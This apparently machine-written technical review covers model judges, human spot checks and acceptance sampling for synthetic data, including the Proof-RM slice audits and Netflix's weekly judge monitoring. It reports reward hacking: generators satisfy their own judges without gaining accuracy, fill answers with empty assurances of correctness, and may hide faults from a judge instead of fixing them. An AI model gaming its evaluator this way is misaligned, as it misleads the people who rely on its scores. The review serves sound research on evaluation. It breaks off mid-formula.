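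Most of the improvement came from having any outside scores at all. On Scale-RAE, scoring one image in sixteen at regular intervals added 9.5 points to the result for a locked judge alone. Scoring at several noise levels added another 4.1 points, and the drift-based selection and correction added only 1.7. Careful selection mattered more when outside scores were scarcer, adding 3.4 points at one image in 64. A developer who wants to try something similar could reasonably start with a simple schedule of outside checks.

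Having the outside preference models score more images did not always improve results. Without the extra noise levels, GenEval peaked at 54.4 when these models scored one image in sixteen, then fell to 53.1 at one in four and 51.5 when they scored every image. When they scored every image, the preference models' own scores rose far more than with any other method. Preference models have blind spots too, and a generator that trains heavily on their scores can exploit those instead.

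### What people saw

The outside models learned from human preferences but are not human judges, and the training used no human verdicts. GenEval is also automated, using an object detector to check the contents of an image. *GenEval* (2023) reported 83% agreement with human annotators, who agreed with each other 88% of the time. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn that such fixed benchmark judges can fail to keep up with newer generators. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 84% of them correct, but this check was also automated.

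Chen and Pan therefore ran a blind study with three human raters and 100 prompts. For each prompt, the raters compared two images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they judged the original generator's image more faithful to the prompt in 67.9% of comparisons with the frozen-judge version and 74.1% of comparisons with the shared-judge version. They saw no clear difference in visual quality, which fits the finding that the errors were in the content, most often in actions, poses and spatial relations.

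The raters also preferred the repaired generator to the one trained on Qwen's scores, in 61.1% of comparisons. They did not compare the repaired generator with the original, so the claim that the repair improved on the original relies on the automated benchmarks.

The study supports the main result, that training on self-scores made the images less faithful. It does not directly test the stale judge or the failed updates, which were checked only against the three preference models. Those models matched the human majority on 75.9% of the prompts that had one. That is accurate enough to detect a large decline, but the exact correlations could differ with human scores.

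### Self-rewarding language models

A self-rewarding language model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own judgments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that the evaluator's reliability was the bottleneck in every category. Self-training tends to work where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code, and to deteriorate elsewhere.

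Even in mathematics, a model can learn to satisfy its own judge without becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer, and training then favoured the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, its acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

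In the notation of the first section, θ barely changed, but f rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and s − f fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Rad and colleagues predict that a judge with s above f slows learning without reversing it, but their theory assumes that s and f stay fixed. Here training itself narrowed the gap between them. The original judge, with its weights frozen, also accepted far more of the new wrong answers, so the answers must have become more convincing. This closely matches Chen and Pan's first finding.

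Judges from other companies did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and the share accepted by a Gemma judge rose from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, more than half of the wrong answers passed after training.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the given one. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The method requires that the judge can solve the problem and that the answers can be compared exactly. A small model that judged computer programs did slightly worse with this method because most of its own solutions were wrong.

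Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the generator from reasoning step by step. With normal reasoning, accuracy was above 80% and the judge overstated it by only about 9 points, so the experiment is most relevant to tasks that the generator often gets wrong.

Self-rewarding can also work well for a while. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained another version of Qwen3-4B on the same kind of problem, using its own estimate of whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as when they trained on the true answers. When they trained it for much longer, the self-score kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had started to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were right. Averaging the scores of four judges did not prevent the collapse.

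When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the true answers to 10% of the training questions, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is the closest language-model parallel to Chen and Pan's sparse outside scoring, but the outside information was better because it consisted of known answers rather than another model's scores.

The evidence on whether to freeze the judge is mixed. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen judge and one that changed with the generator. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) reports that a fixed judge reduced training loss more, but that loss measures how well the model fits the judge's preferences, not whether its answers are good. Some judges have improved while training alongside a generator, as in *J-Zero* (2026), where accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Sharing weights is a risk,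 but it does not always damage the judge.

The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models that reward whichever answer they give most often, so a confident mistake earns a high reward. In controlled arithmetic experiments that held the total amount of error equal, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. This is a reason to worry more about a lenient judge than a strict one, at least in this kind of training.

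To fix this, they trained several models and pooled the answers. This improved results by 6.2% over the best method that relied on a single model's own rewards, and came within 3.6% of training on true labels. Pooling may have succeeded where panels of judges failed because each model produced its own answers instead of judging one it was given.

In all of these experiments, the generator could adapt to the judge, which cannot happen when a developer filters a text dataset once. But strong selection can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. The judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate for a single program, and 59 points above it for the program the judge scored highest of the 16. Selecting that program raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%. A pipeline that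 keeps the top-scoring candidate from a large batch therefore needs human labels on the items it selects, because error rates measured on ordinary candidates would overstate the judge's reliability.

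## Proof data accepted or discarded in slices after human checks

People can also decide which parts of a dataset to keep without reading every item. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, did this while building training data for ProofVerifier, a model that reads a mathematical proof and decides whether it is correct. (An earlier version of the paper calls the model ProofRM.)

Training it requires many proofs, some labelled correct and others incorrect. Comparing final answers cannot supply these labels, because a flawed proof can still reach the right conclusion. An item here is a proof with its label, and it is valid if the label is right, so a bad proof labelled "incorrect" is a valid item.

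### Five verdicts, then three rounds of checks

The problems came from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the Putnam competition for university students, and OlympiadBench, a collection of competition and examination problems. Four models wrote the proofs, either from scratch, by rephrasing a known proof, or by filling in key steps that the researchers had removed from a known proof. Each combination of problem source, method and model formed a slice.

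DeepSeek-R1 then judged every proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged it once. The pipeline kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

People checked samples from each slice in three rounds of increasing size, with a target of at least 30 proofs per slice. The models' labels had to match the human labels for 75% of the sample in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. A slice that failed any round was discarded entirely.

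Of the 30 slices audited, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checks took under 100 human hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling everything by hand.

The other 12 slices failed even though five model verdicts had agreed on every item. People agreed with those verdicts an average of 72% of the time in these slices, and 50% in the worst one. Across all 30 slices, the audit table lists 657 proofs that appear to have had unanimous verdicts, and people disagreed with the verdict on about 95 of them (14%).

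GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each right about 75% of the time on the paper's test set. If five independent judges with that accuracy all agreed, they would be wrong only 0.4% of the time (0.25⁵ / (0.25⁵ + 0.75⁵)), far less often than the actual judges were. The gap is another sign of the shared errors described in the section on student programs. Three of the five verdicts also came from the same model.

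*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests that humans review only the disputed items for its own three judges. The same approach would have missed all 95 errors here.

| | Slices audited | Slices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator** | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 1 |
| **Method** | | |
| Write from scratch | 10 | 8 |
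| Rephrase a known proof | 9 | 6 |
| Fill in removed steps | 11 | 4 |

DeepSeek-R1 cast most of the votes and also wrote the proofs that passed most often. The audit doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 judges its own proofs better or whether its proofs are easier to judge.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Yang and colleagues' procedure is a form of acceptance sampling, which engineers developed for manufactured goods. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch of similar items, counts the defects, and accepts the batch if the count is within a preset limit. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig worked out the mathematics for the Bell telephone system.

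They began with the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a lot whose quality is only just unacceptable. They noted that a customer would rather have a limit on the share of delivered lots that are bad. But that share also depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, which the inspector does not know in advance. The consumer's risk depends only on the inspection plan.

In their example, each lot has 1,000 parts, the tolerance is 5% defective, and the consumer's risk is 10%. The inspector checks 130 parts and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are defective. Otherwise the inspector checks the whole lot. If the factory normally produces 1% defective parts, the inspector checks an average of 164 parts per lot.

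A plan can also fail good lots. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines the producer's risk as the chance that product of normal quality fails the sample test. For lots of 1,000 with a 3% tolerance, checking 75 parts and allowing no defects gives the same consumer's risk as checking 170 and allowing two. But if the normal defect rate is 0.45%, the smaller sample fails 29% of the time and the larger one only 4%. Since a failed lot needs a full inspection, the plan with the smaller sample requires more inspections overall, 340 per lot compared with 205.

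*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, rightly stresses that the method's purpose is to decide what to do with a lot. Estimating the lot's exact quality is a different task that usually takes a larger sample. The method is older than the Second World War, when the page says the military first applied it to bullets. Dodge and Romig date the idea of consumer's risk to 1924 and describe extensive use since.

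Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied the method to labelled datasets. They tested it on 3,380 sentences of news text, 6.4% of which had labelling errors. A plan designed to accept data with 1% errors and reject data with 3% needed a fixed sample of 585 sentences. Checking one sentence at a time and stopping once the outcome was clear took 92 sentences on average, because the error rate was well above 3%. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803.

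The three rounds in the proof audit could save labour in the same way, by discarding the worst slices early. But people checked at least 22 proofs even in the slices that failed, perhaps because the checked proofs also served as a test set.

### What 27 agreements in 30 guarantee

A slice with 30 checked proofs passes the last round with at least 27 agreements. Suppose that p is the true agreement between the models' labels and the human ones across the slice. The chance of 27 or more agreements is

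P(X ≥ 27) = Σ<sub>k=27</sub><sup>30</sup> C(30, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>30−k</sup>

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 proofs agree. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 10%. At p = 0.791, the chance of exactly three disagreements is 6.6%, of two 2.7%, of one 0.7% and of none 0.1%, which adds up to about 10%.

With 27 agreements, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) one-sided 90% lower bound on the true agreement rate is 79.1%. If the true rate were lower, a slice would reach 27 agreements less than one time in ten. Klie and colleagues recommend exact bounds because the textbook approximation works poorly when errors are rare.

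The plan determines only how likely each slice is to pass. The share of accepted slices with true agreement above 79.1% also depends on how many bad slices enter the audit, as Dodge and Romig saw, so the bound does not mean that this share is 90%. The table's middle column shows the last round alone, and the right-hand column shows a larger sample with the same 90% requirement.

| True agreement in the slice | Passes with 30 checks | Passes with 100 checks |
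|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 65% | 58% |
| 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 1% | Below 0.01% |

Thirty checks are enough to reject a slice with 70% agreement, but about one in eight slices with 80% agreement would be accepted. More checks separate good slices from bad ones much better, but a slice right at the threshold still has close to a 50% chance of being accepted.

The earlier rounds make it harder for every slice to pass. The planned sample sizes were 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the proofs, so if the last round has 30 checks, the first has about six. Two disagreements in six are enough to fail a slice, so a slice with a true agreement rate of 90% would fail the first round 11% of the time.

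The actual samples were also smaller than the calculation assumes. In ten slices, people checked fewer than 30 proofs, and only 15 to 28 proofs per slice seem to have had the unanimous verdicts that the agreement rate is based on. Even so, the accepted slice with the fewest such proofs had 14 agreements in 15, which gives a lower bound of 76%.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every check as independent. Klie and colleagues warn that items that depend on each other should be sampled together, for example as whole sentences instead of single words. Yang and colleagues sampled whole problems, which keeps the training and test problems separate, but their formula counts individual proofs. Their main test set has 238 proofs of 51 problems. If the judges misread a problem, they will probably misjudge several of its proofs, so 30 proofs of a few problems provide less evidence than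 30 proofs of 30 different problems.

The 94.3% average is probably a little high too, because the same samples were used to select the slices and to measure them. If every slice had a true agreement of 90%, those that passed with 30 checks each would still average 93.3% in their samples, because the slices with unluckily low samples would have been removed. A fresh sample from the accepted slices would give a fairer figure.

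### Why the slice is the unit

Dodge and Romig required each lot to contain items made under the "same essential conditions" and advised against combining batches that were likely to differ in quality. A slice meets this requirement fairly well, because one generator wrote all the proofs in it, in the same way, for problems from the same source.

A random sample of the whole dataset could easily miss a bad slice. If a fault affects only one slice, making up 2% of the data, a random sample of 300 contains about 6 items from that slice. If half of those were mislabeled, as in the worst slice here, the sample would contain only about three such errors, mixed with errors from the rest of the data. The error rate for the whole dataset would rise by about one percentage point, well within the sampling error. Thirty checks on the slice itself would find about 15 errors.

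Agreement also depended on the combination of problem source, generator and method. For proofs rephrased by GPT-5-mini, it was 95% on OlympiadBench and 91% on Putnam, but 67% on USAMO. On Putnam problems, Gemini's rephrased proofs passed with 92% agreement, while the proofs it wrote from scratch failed with 62%. An audit by generator or method alone would have averaged these results together.

The number of human checks depends mainly on the number of slices and hardly at all on their size, so dividing the data more finely requires more checks. A slice of 10,000 proofs needs about as many checks as one of 500. The method therefore suits pipelines that produce a lot of data under a few fixed conditions.

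Developers can also discard data in batches without involving people. *Team, Then Trim* (2026), which generates rows for data tables, rejects a whole batch if automated checks suggest that it would not help train a predictive model. This costs less than human checks and measures usefulness directly, but it does not show whether individual items are correct.

### Errors that stay and hard cases that go

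People checked the slices before the pipeline generated most of the data. The audited slices contained 1,975 generated proofs in total, while the final training set has 15,076 machine-written proofs with machine labels. That set has 20,904 items, including some short-answer problems and some deliberately poor proofs. In a few USAMO slices, people checked every proof that existed at the time.

The sample is therefore evidence about proofs the pipeline had not yet written. This is reasonable if the prompts and models stay the same, but a single audit at the start can't detect later changes, unlike the repeated samples at Netflix described in the next section.

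Accepting a slice also leaves its errors in place. If the audit's error rate of about 6% holds, roughly 860 of the 15,076 labels are wrong. The audit can't identify them, because it is used only to decide whether to keep the slice.

Some of these errors may be concentrated in one class. In the slice of OlympiadBench proofs that GPT-5-mini had rephrased, the sample had 21 positive cases and one negative, and people and models disagreed on the negative one. The slice passed with 95% agreement, but the audit gives almost no evidence of how well the models label incorrect proofs in it. A separate minimum for each class would fix this but would require more checks where incorrect proofs are rare.

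Discarding a slice wastes good data, since nearly three quarters of the labels in the failed slices were right. Dodge and Romig would have inspected every item in those slices and kept the good ones. Discarding whole slices makes more sense for synthetic data, because generating another proof costs far less than having an expert read one.

The bigger problem is probably the loss of difficult examples. Proofs with filled-in steps often have subtle flaws, which Yang and colleagues describe as harder to notice and closer to human mistakes. Such cases are the most important for training a proof checker, but only 4 of those 11 slices passed, and all four OlympiadBench slices failed. It was right to reject labels that were often wrong, but doing so left a larger share of easier proofs in the data.

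Requiring five matching verdicts has a similar effect within each slice, because judges tend to disagree on hard items. About a quarter of the proofs that people checked seem to have lacked a unanimous verdict. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test for models that check final answers. They instead removed items on which three small models agreed, because those were too easy to be useful. A stronger model then judged the rest with several prompts, and people labelled the items still in dispute. This keeps the hard cases, but it takes more expert time and does not look for errors on which the judges agree.

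The human labels may also contain errors, whereas Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect. People checked 861 proofs in under 100 hours, an average of under seven minutes each, which is quick for competition mathematics. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert takes hours to annotate one Olympiad-level problem. If the checkers missed flaws that the models had also missed, agreement with careful human judgment would be lower than 94.3%.

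### How the trained models performed

Yang and colleagues used the data to train three open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its verdict matched the label. They tested the models on problems kept out of training, including proofs on which the five verdicts had disagreed. Human experts had labelled each of these proofs twice. A second test used human-labelled proofs that other researchers had collected for the Open Proof Corpus.

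| Model | Accuracy on own test | Accuracy on Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before and after training | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, before and after training | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, before and after training | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.6% | Not reported |

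On the first test, all three trained models beat two of the judges that had labelled their training data. This is possible because the unanimous labels in the accepted slices were more accurate than either judge's verdicts on the test set. The second test is more demanding because its proofs came from a different pipeline. On that test, the largest model gained 11 points but stayed slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 (83.1%). The first test had only 238 proofs and the second 292, so small differences between models mean little.

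The smallest model also helped select the best of several candidate proofs for 18 recent competition problems. It did better than it had before training and matched or beat some leading commercial models.

Models rewarded for the right verdict sometimes reached it through repetitive or meaningless reasoning, and the reward reinforced this until their performance collapsed. Yang and colleagues added another judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, to penalise incoherent reasoning, and training then remained stable for more than 300 steps.

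They spot-checked this judge as well. It flagged between 0.6% and 2% of outputs, and people agreed with more than 96% of about 50 flags. They also agreed with 96% of 50 decisions not to flag an output, which implies that about 4% of the unflagged outputs were incoherent. If so, the judge missed between two and seven times as many incoherent outputs as it caught. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two errors in 50, but the judge was evidently useful even though it missed some incoherent outputs.

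The results show that the labels were good enough to train on. It is less clear how much the slice audit contributed, because measuring its effect would require a comparison with a model trained on all 30 slices. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. If so, a model might tolerate some of the discarded slices. By contrast, Yang and colleagues warn that even a few imprecise rewards can impede learning or teach shortcuts.

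## Weekly human samples at Netflix

The proof audit happened only once, but at Netflix people checked a model judge every week while it was in use. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company screened short texts that tell members why it is recommending a title, usually by comparing it to something they have watched. During Netflix's experiments, a generator wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week.

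Netflix showed the texts to members and did not use them as training data. The acceptance problem is the same as for synthetic training data, because one model writes far more items than people can read and another decides which to keep. But a single bad explanation can mislead everyone who sees it, whereas a bad training item probably matters only if there are many like it.

### Accept, revise or drop

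The judge had separate instructions for three essential criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential. An explanation that met all three was ready to show to members. If it failed any, the generator received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed, and the pipeline dropped the rest.

Retries let the generator fix faults in good ideas, but they also give bad items more chances to pass. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of bad drafts, and the generator cannot write a good explanation for a particular title. If the judge's errors were independent, it would accept one of the four drafts 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Errors on similar drafts are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower. But the generator also receives the judge's objections, and it may hide the fault instead of fixing it.

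### Tuning the judge on human reasons

Before the experiments, Netflix built a benchmark of about 900 explanations with human labels. Its writing experts made up some of them to cover known faults, a model wrote others as borderline cases, and the rest came from the generator. When raters failed an explanation, they wrote down why.

About 54% of the benchmark items were bad. Kong and colleagues kept the two classes nearly equal because they needed many bad examples to tune and test the judge, although bad explanations are far rarer in the generator's normal output. The benchmark results are therefore not error rates for live items. For example, if a judge accepts 95% of good items and 10% of bad ones, about 11% of the items it accepts from the benchmark will be bad. If only 5% of live candidates were bad, about 0.6% of the accepted items would be bad. The judge's s and f may also differ on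 live items, since many benchmark items are deliberately difficult.

The tuning process changed only the judge's written criteria. The judge gave a verdict and a reason for each item. When the judge and a human both rejected an item, a second model compared their reasons. Another model then rewrote the criteria, using the items with wrong verdicts and those the judge had rejected for the wrong reason. Wrong reasons matter because the generator uses the judge's reasons to revise the text. People checked the second model's comparisons on 300 pairs of reasons and agreed with 98.6% of them, though comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation.

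Each version of the criteria received a score:

score = 3(1 − f) + s + r

Here r is the share of bad items that the judge rejected for the same reason as the human did. Catching bad items has triple weight because members see a bad explanation that passes, while a good one that is rejected gets another try or at worst goes unused.

In live use, this preference is much stronger than three to one, because the weights apply to rates and bad items are rare. If 5% of 10,000 candidates are bad, lowering f by one point catches 5 more of them. The score would be no lower even if s fell by three points, which means rejecting 285 more good items. That may be reasonable when rejected items get another attempt, but a developer who discards rejected training data could lose a lot of good material.

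Kong and colleagues compared this method with tuning on labels alone, using eight random splits of the benchmark. Including reasons helped the judge catch more bad items on two of the three criteria, but on one of those two it also rejected more good items. On the third, the original instructions already performed close to the best possible level.

### The weekly check

Netflix's catalogue changes constantly, so even an unchanged judge could drift. This can happen to judges that did well on a fixed benchmark before launch, as *PromptOps* (2026) points out in proposing a system for maintaining them. Netflix therefore took fresh samples:

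1. **Draw the sample.** Each week, Netflix took about 300 explanations from three groups: those served at once, those served after revision, and those dropped. It gave extra weight to newer titles, where new kinds of error were most likely, and kept the proportions the same every week.
2. **Label it.** At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference label.
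3. **Score everyone.** Netflix scored both the judge and each individual rater against the majority label, using the same measures as in the tuning.
4. **Compare.** The judge had to score no lower than the raters' average minus two standard deviations. This rule applied to the whole sample and separately to new titles.
5. **Respond.** If the judge fell below the limit on any measure, an alarm would start automatic retuning. A person would have to approve the new criteria before they went live.

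The new labels also joined the benchmark.

Because the sample included dropped explanations, reviewers could estimate how many good ones the judge rejected. They could also check whether explanations served after revision had their faults fixed or merely passed the judge. Estimates for the whole stream would require reweighting the raw results, as with the enriched sample in the text-to-SQL audit.

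### Testing the alarm rule

Suppose that the majority of raters marks 60 of the 300 explanations as bad. The table shows how many of those 60 the judge must catch to avoid an alarm, depending on how well three raters do. (It uses the sample formula for the standard deviation.)

| Raters | Bad items each rater caught | Average | Standard deviation | Judge must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 58, 56, 54 | 56 | 2 | 52 (87%) |
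| Uneven | 58, 50, 42 | 50 | 8 | 34 (57%) |
| Equally weak | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 (83%) |

A judge that caught only 40 of the 60 bad items would trigger the alarm if the raters were careful, but it would pass with the uneven raters. One poorly trained rater is enough to weaken the test this much.

Kong and colleagues intended the limit to change with the difficulty of the sample. People should disagree more on a harder sample, which widens the band, so the judge isn't penalised for items that people also find hard. But the standard deviation measures how much the raters' scores differ, which is only loosely related to difficulty. The uneven raters and the equally weak raters missed the same total number of bad items, yet the judge's limit differs by 16 between the two cases.

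The rule can also be too strict. With the equally weak raters, a judge exactly as good as they were would fall below the limit by chance in about four out of every ten weeks.

*Beyond correlation* (2024) supports the worry about noisy raters, finding that model judges seem to match the human majority largely because the labels are noisy. On items where people nearly always agreed with each other, the judges agreed with them much less. Scoring the judge separately on items with unanimous human labels would therefore be useful.

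In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used a similar band to test 54 models that graded answers to questions. They calculated the standard deviation from the agreement between just three pairs of human raters. Widening the band from one standard deviation to 1.96, close to Netflix's two, raised the number of models that qualified from 27 to 33.

Another flaw works against the judge. Each rater's own vote counts towards the majority label, so raters are partly compared with themselves. If three raters and a judge each independently caught 80% of the truly bad items, the raters would score about 86% against their own majority, while the judge would score only 80%. (This leaves aside good items that the raters wrongly failed.)

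*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids this by leaving out one rater at a time and checking whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the others. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It only compares the judge with the available raters, so it doesn't show whether either is good enough.

A fixed minimum alongside the band would address that problem. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that tracks s − f. The system's judges assess conversations between customers and AI agents that represent businesses.

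These judges had been in use for more than a year when people first audited them on live conversations. The audit found an s − f of −0.022, no better than chance, on whether the agent had failed at something it could have done, even though tests of the individual components had looked acceptable.

After several rounds of audits and revisions, s − f reached 0.55, compared with 0.61 for human reviewers assisted by the judge. Luo and Gao changed the guidelines, the judges and the raters' training during the same period, so they cannot say which change helped most. But regular checks would probably have revealed a judge this poor much earlier.

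### No alarms, but new faults

Netflix ran its main trial for five weeks with tens of millions of members. The judge stayed within the band on every measure in every weekly sample, including on new titles, so the automatic retuning never started. Members who saw explanations watched more unfamiliar material than those who saw none (a relative increase of 0.2%). This suggests the explanations were useful, but it doesn't test the judge, because the trial had no comparison with unfiltered explanations.

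The lack of alarms is modest evidence that the judge remained reliable. But five weeks is a short time, and a loose alarm rule could also have produced no alarms. Kong and colleagues report neither the judge's weekly scores nor the width of the band, so readers can't separate the two explanations.

The reviewers still found faults that the agreement scores did not show. In some borderline cases, the verdict depended on how confidently the explanation was worded. Other faults were specific to a genre, such as those in comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings. Some explanations met all the essential criteria but still read as confusing or oddly framed.

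Agreement scores can't reveal faults like those in the third group. The raters and the judge worked from the same guidelines, so if the guidelines didn't cover a fault, both would pass the item and agree. When a pattern recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines and retuned the judge to match. People who spot-check synthetic data should therefore be able to record objections outside the criteria as well as pass or fail each item.

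### How people's criteria change

Reading the output led Netflix's experts to change their idea of a good explanation. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had already seen this in a study of nine software practitioners, and named it criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The participants used a tool that turns criteria into automated checks. Most applied it to lists of well-known people and things that GPT-3.5 had extracted from tweets, and graded a sample of these lists as good or bad.

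The participants added criteria when they found new kinds of fault, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more output, they wanted to require this only of most items. One participant also admitted to failing outputs just to be consistent with earlier grades.

The study was small, and the sessions lasted only about an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The first labels in a spot-check may therefore follow a different rule from the last ones, so the first few outputs are worth grading again at the end.

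Disagreement with a judge can also prompt people to refine their criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes experts who compared their assessments of a chatbot's answers with a model judge's scores. The mismatches led them to clarify the wording and adjust the rating scales. But seeing the judge's verdict first could influence people's own verdicts, so at Meta the first reviewer labels each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict.

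Raters' standards can also shift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It included only models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again later.

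People's preferences between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model won just as often at the end of the data as at the start. The voting records don't include the questions, so harder questions could explain part of the trend, although the trend also appeared for easy questions. This matters for acceptance gates because keeping or discarding an item is an absolute judgment, the kind that drifted.

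Individual verdicts can also vary without a clear trend. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance, but individual ratings were only moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings).

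Zhang and colleagues also tuned a model evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. Ratings seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. Because this correction relies on one idea per person, the result is weak evidence that standards shifted, but it shows that a judge tuned to a single round of ratings may partly be fitting noise.

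A change in human standards can look exactly like a failing judge. Suppose that raters used to fail 5% of items and now fail 10%, including all the kinds they failed before. A judge that still applied the old standard perfectly would catch only half of what they now call bad. Netflix's alarm would probably sound, but it could not show whether the judge, the items or the people had changed. (A fixed set with unchanging labels, covered in the next section, helps to separate these causes.)

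Retuning also works poorly if the benchmark mixes old and new standards. Netflix added about 300 labels to its benchmark each week. After a few months most labels would be recent, but the original 900 would still follow the first version of the guidelines. Unless someone relabels the affected items after each revision, retuning will pull the judge partly back towards abandoned criteria.

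## A fixed human-labelled set that detects changes in the judge

When a judge's scores fall, weekly samples like Netflix's don't show whether the generator has got worse or the judge has become stricter. A developer who guesses wrong will either rework a generator that hasn't got worse or dismiss a real decline in the data.

### Judges that change without notice

Many developers use a judge hosted by a vendor, so it can change even if they do nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with downloadable weights, so developers can avoid such changes by running their own copy of the model.

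Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine vendors they examined publish a list that matches general names to dated versions. Even a dated version may not be stable. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which used a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator, an effect that appeared in the May runs was absent from all eight June runs under the same protocol. A silent update is the most likely explanation, though this is a single case.

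An anchor set is a fixed set of items with unchanging human labels, which a model judge scores again at intervals to check whether its scoring has changed. Examiners have long faced the same problem with human markers. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) gives its current scorers some answers that earlier scorers marked, and compares the two sets of scores. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, consider such a check necessary whenever a test reuses written-answer questions, because the raters may have drifted.

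### Two monitors side by side

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines an anchor set with an ordinary quality monitor, in which a cheap judge scores every new item and a strong judge scores a random 30%. The monitor raises an alarm if there is enough evidence that quality has fallen by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for any topic and criterion. Li calls whatever produces the items "the system", which for synthetic data is the generator.

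The anchor monitor uses 200 items with human labels. After every fifth new item, the strong judge also scores one anchor, drawn at random. If y is the judge's score and h is the human label, the rescaled gap between them is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge matched the human label, and a lower value means it was stricter. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores the whole set, and the average g becomes the baseline, g₀.

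A worse generator cannot affect the anchors or their labels, so only a change in the judge can move the average gap away from g₀. But the monitor cannot detect errors that the judge made from the start. If the judge was already too lenient, g₀ includes that leniency, so it will never cause an alarm.

### A bet that the gap has moved

Individual gaps vary, so the monitor has to decide when a run of low or high values is more than chance. Li treats this as a betting game, an approach that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every anchor that g will fall below the baseline. The capital K then changes as follows:

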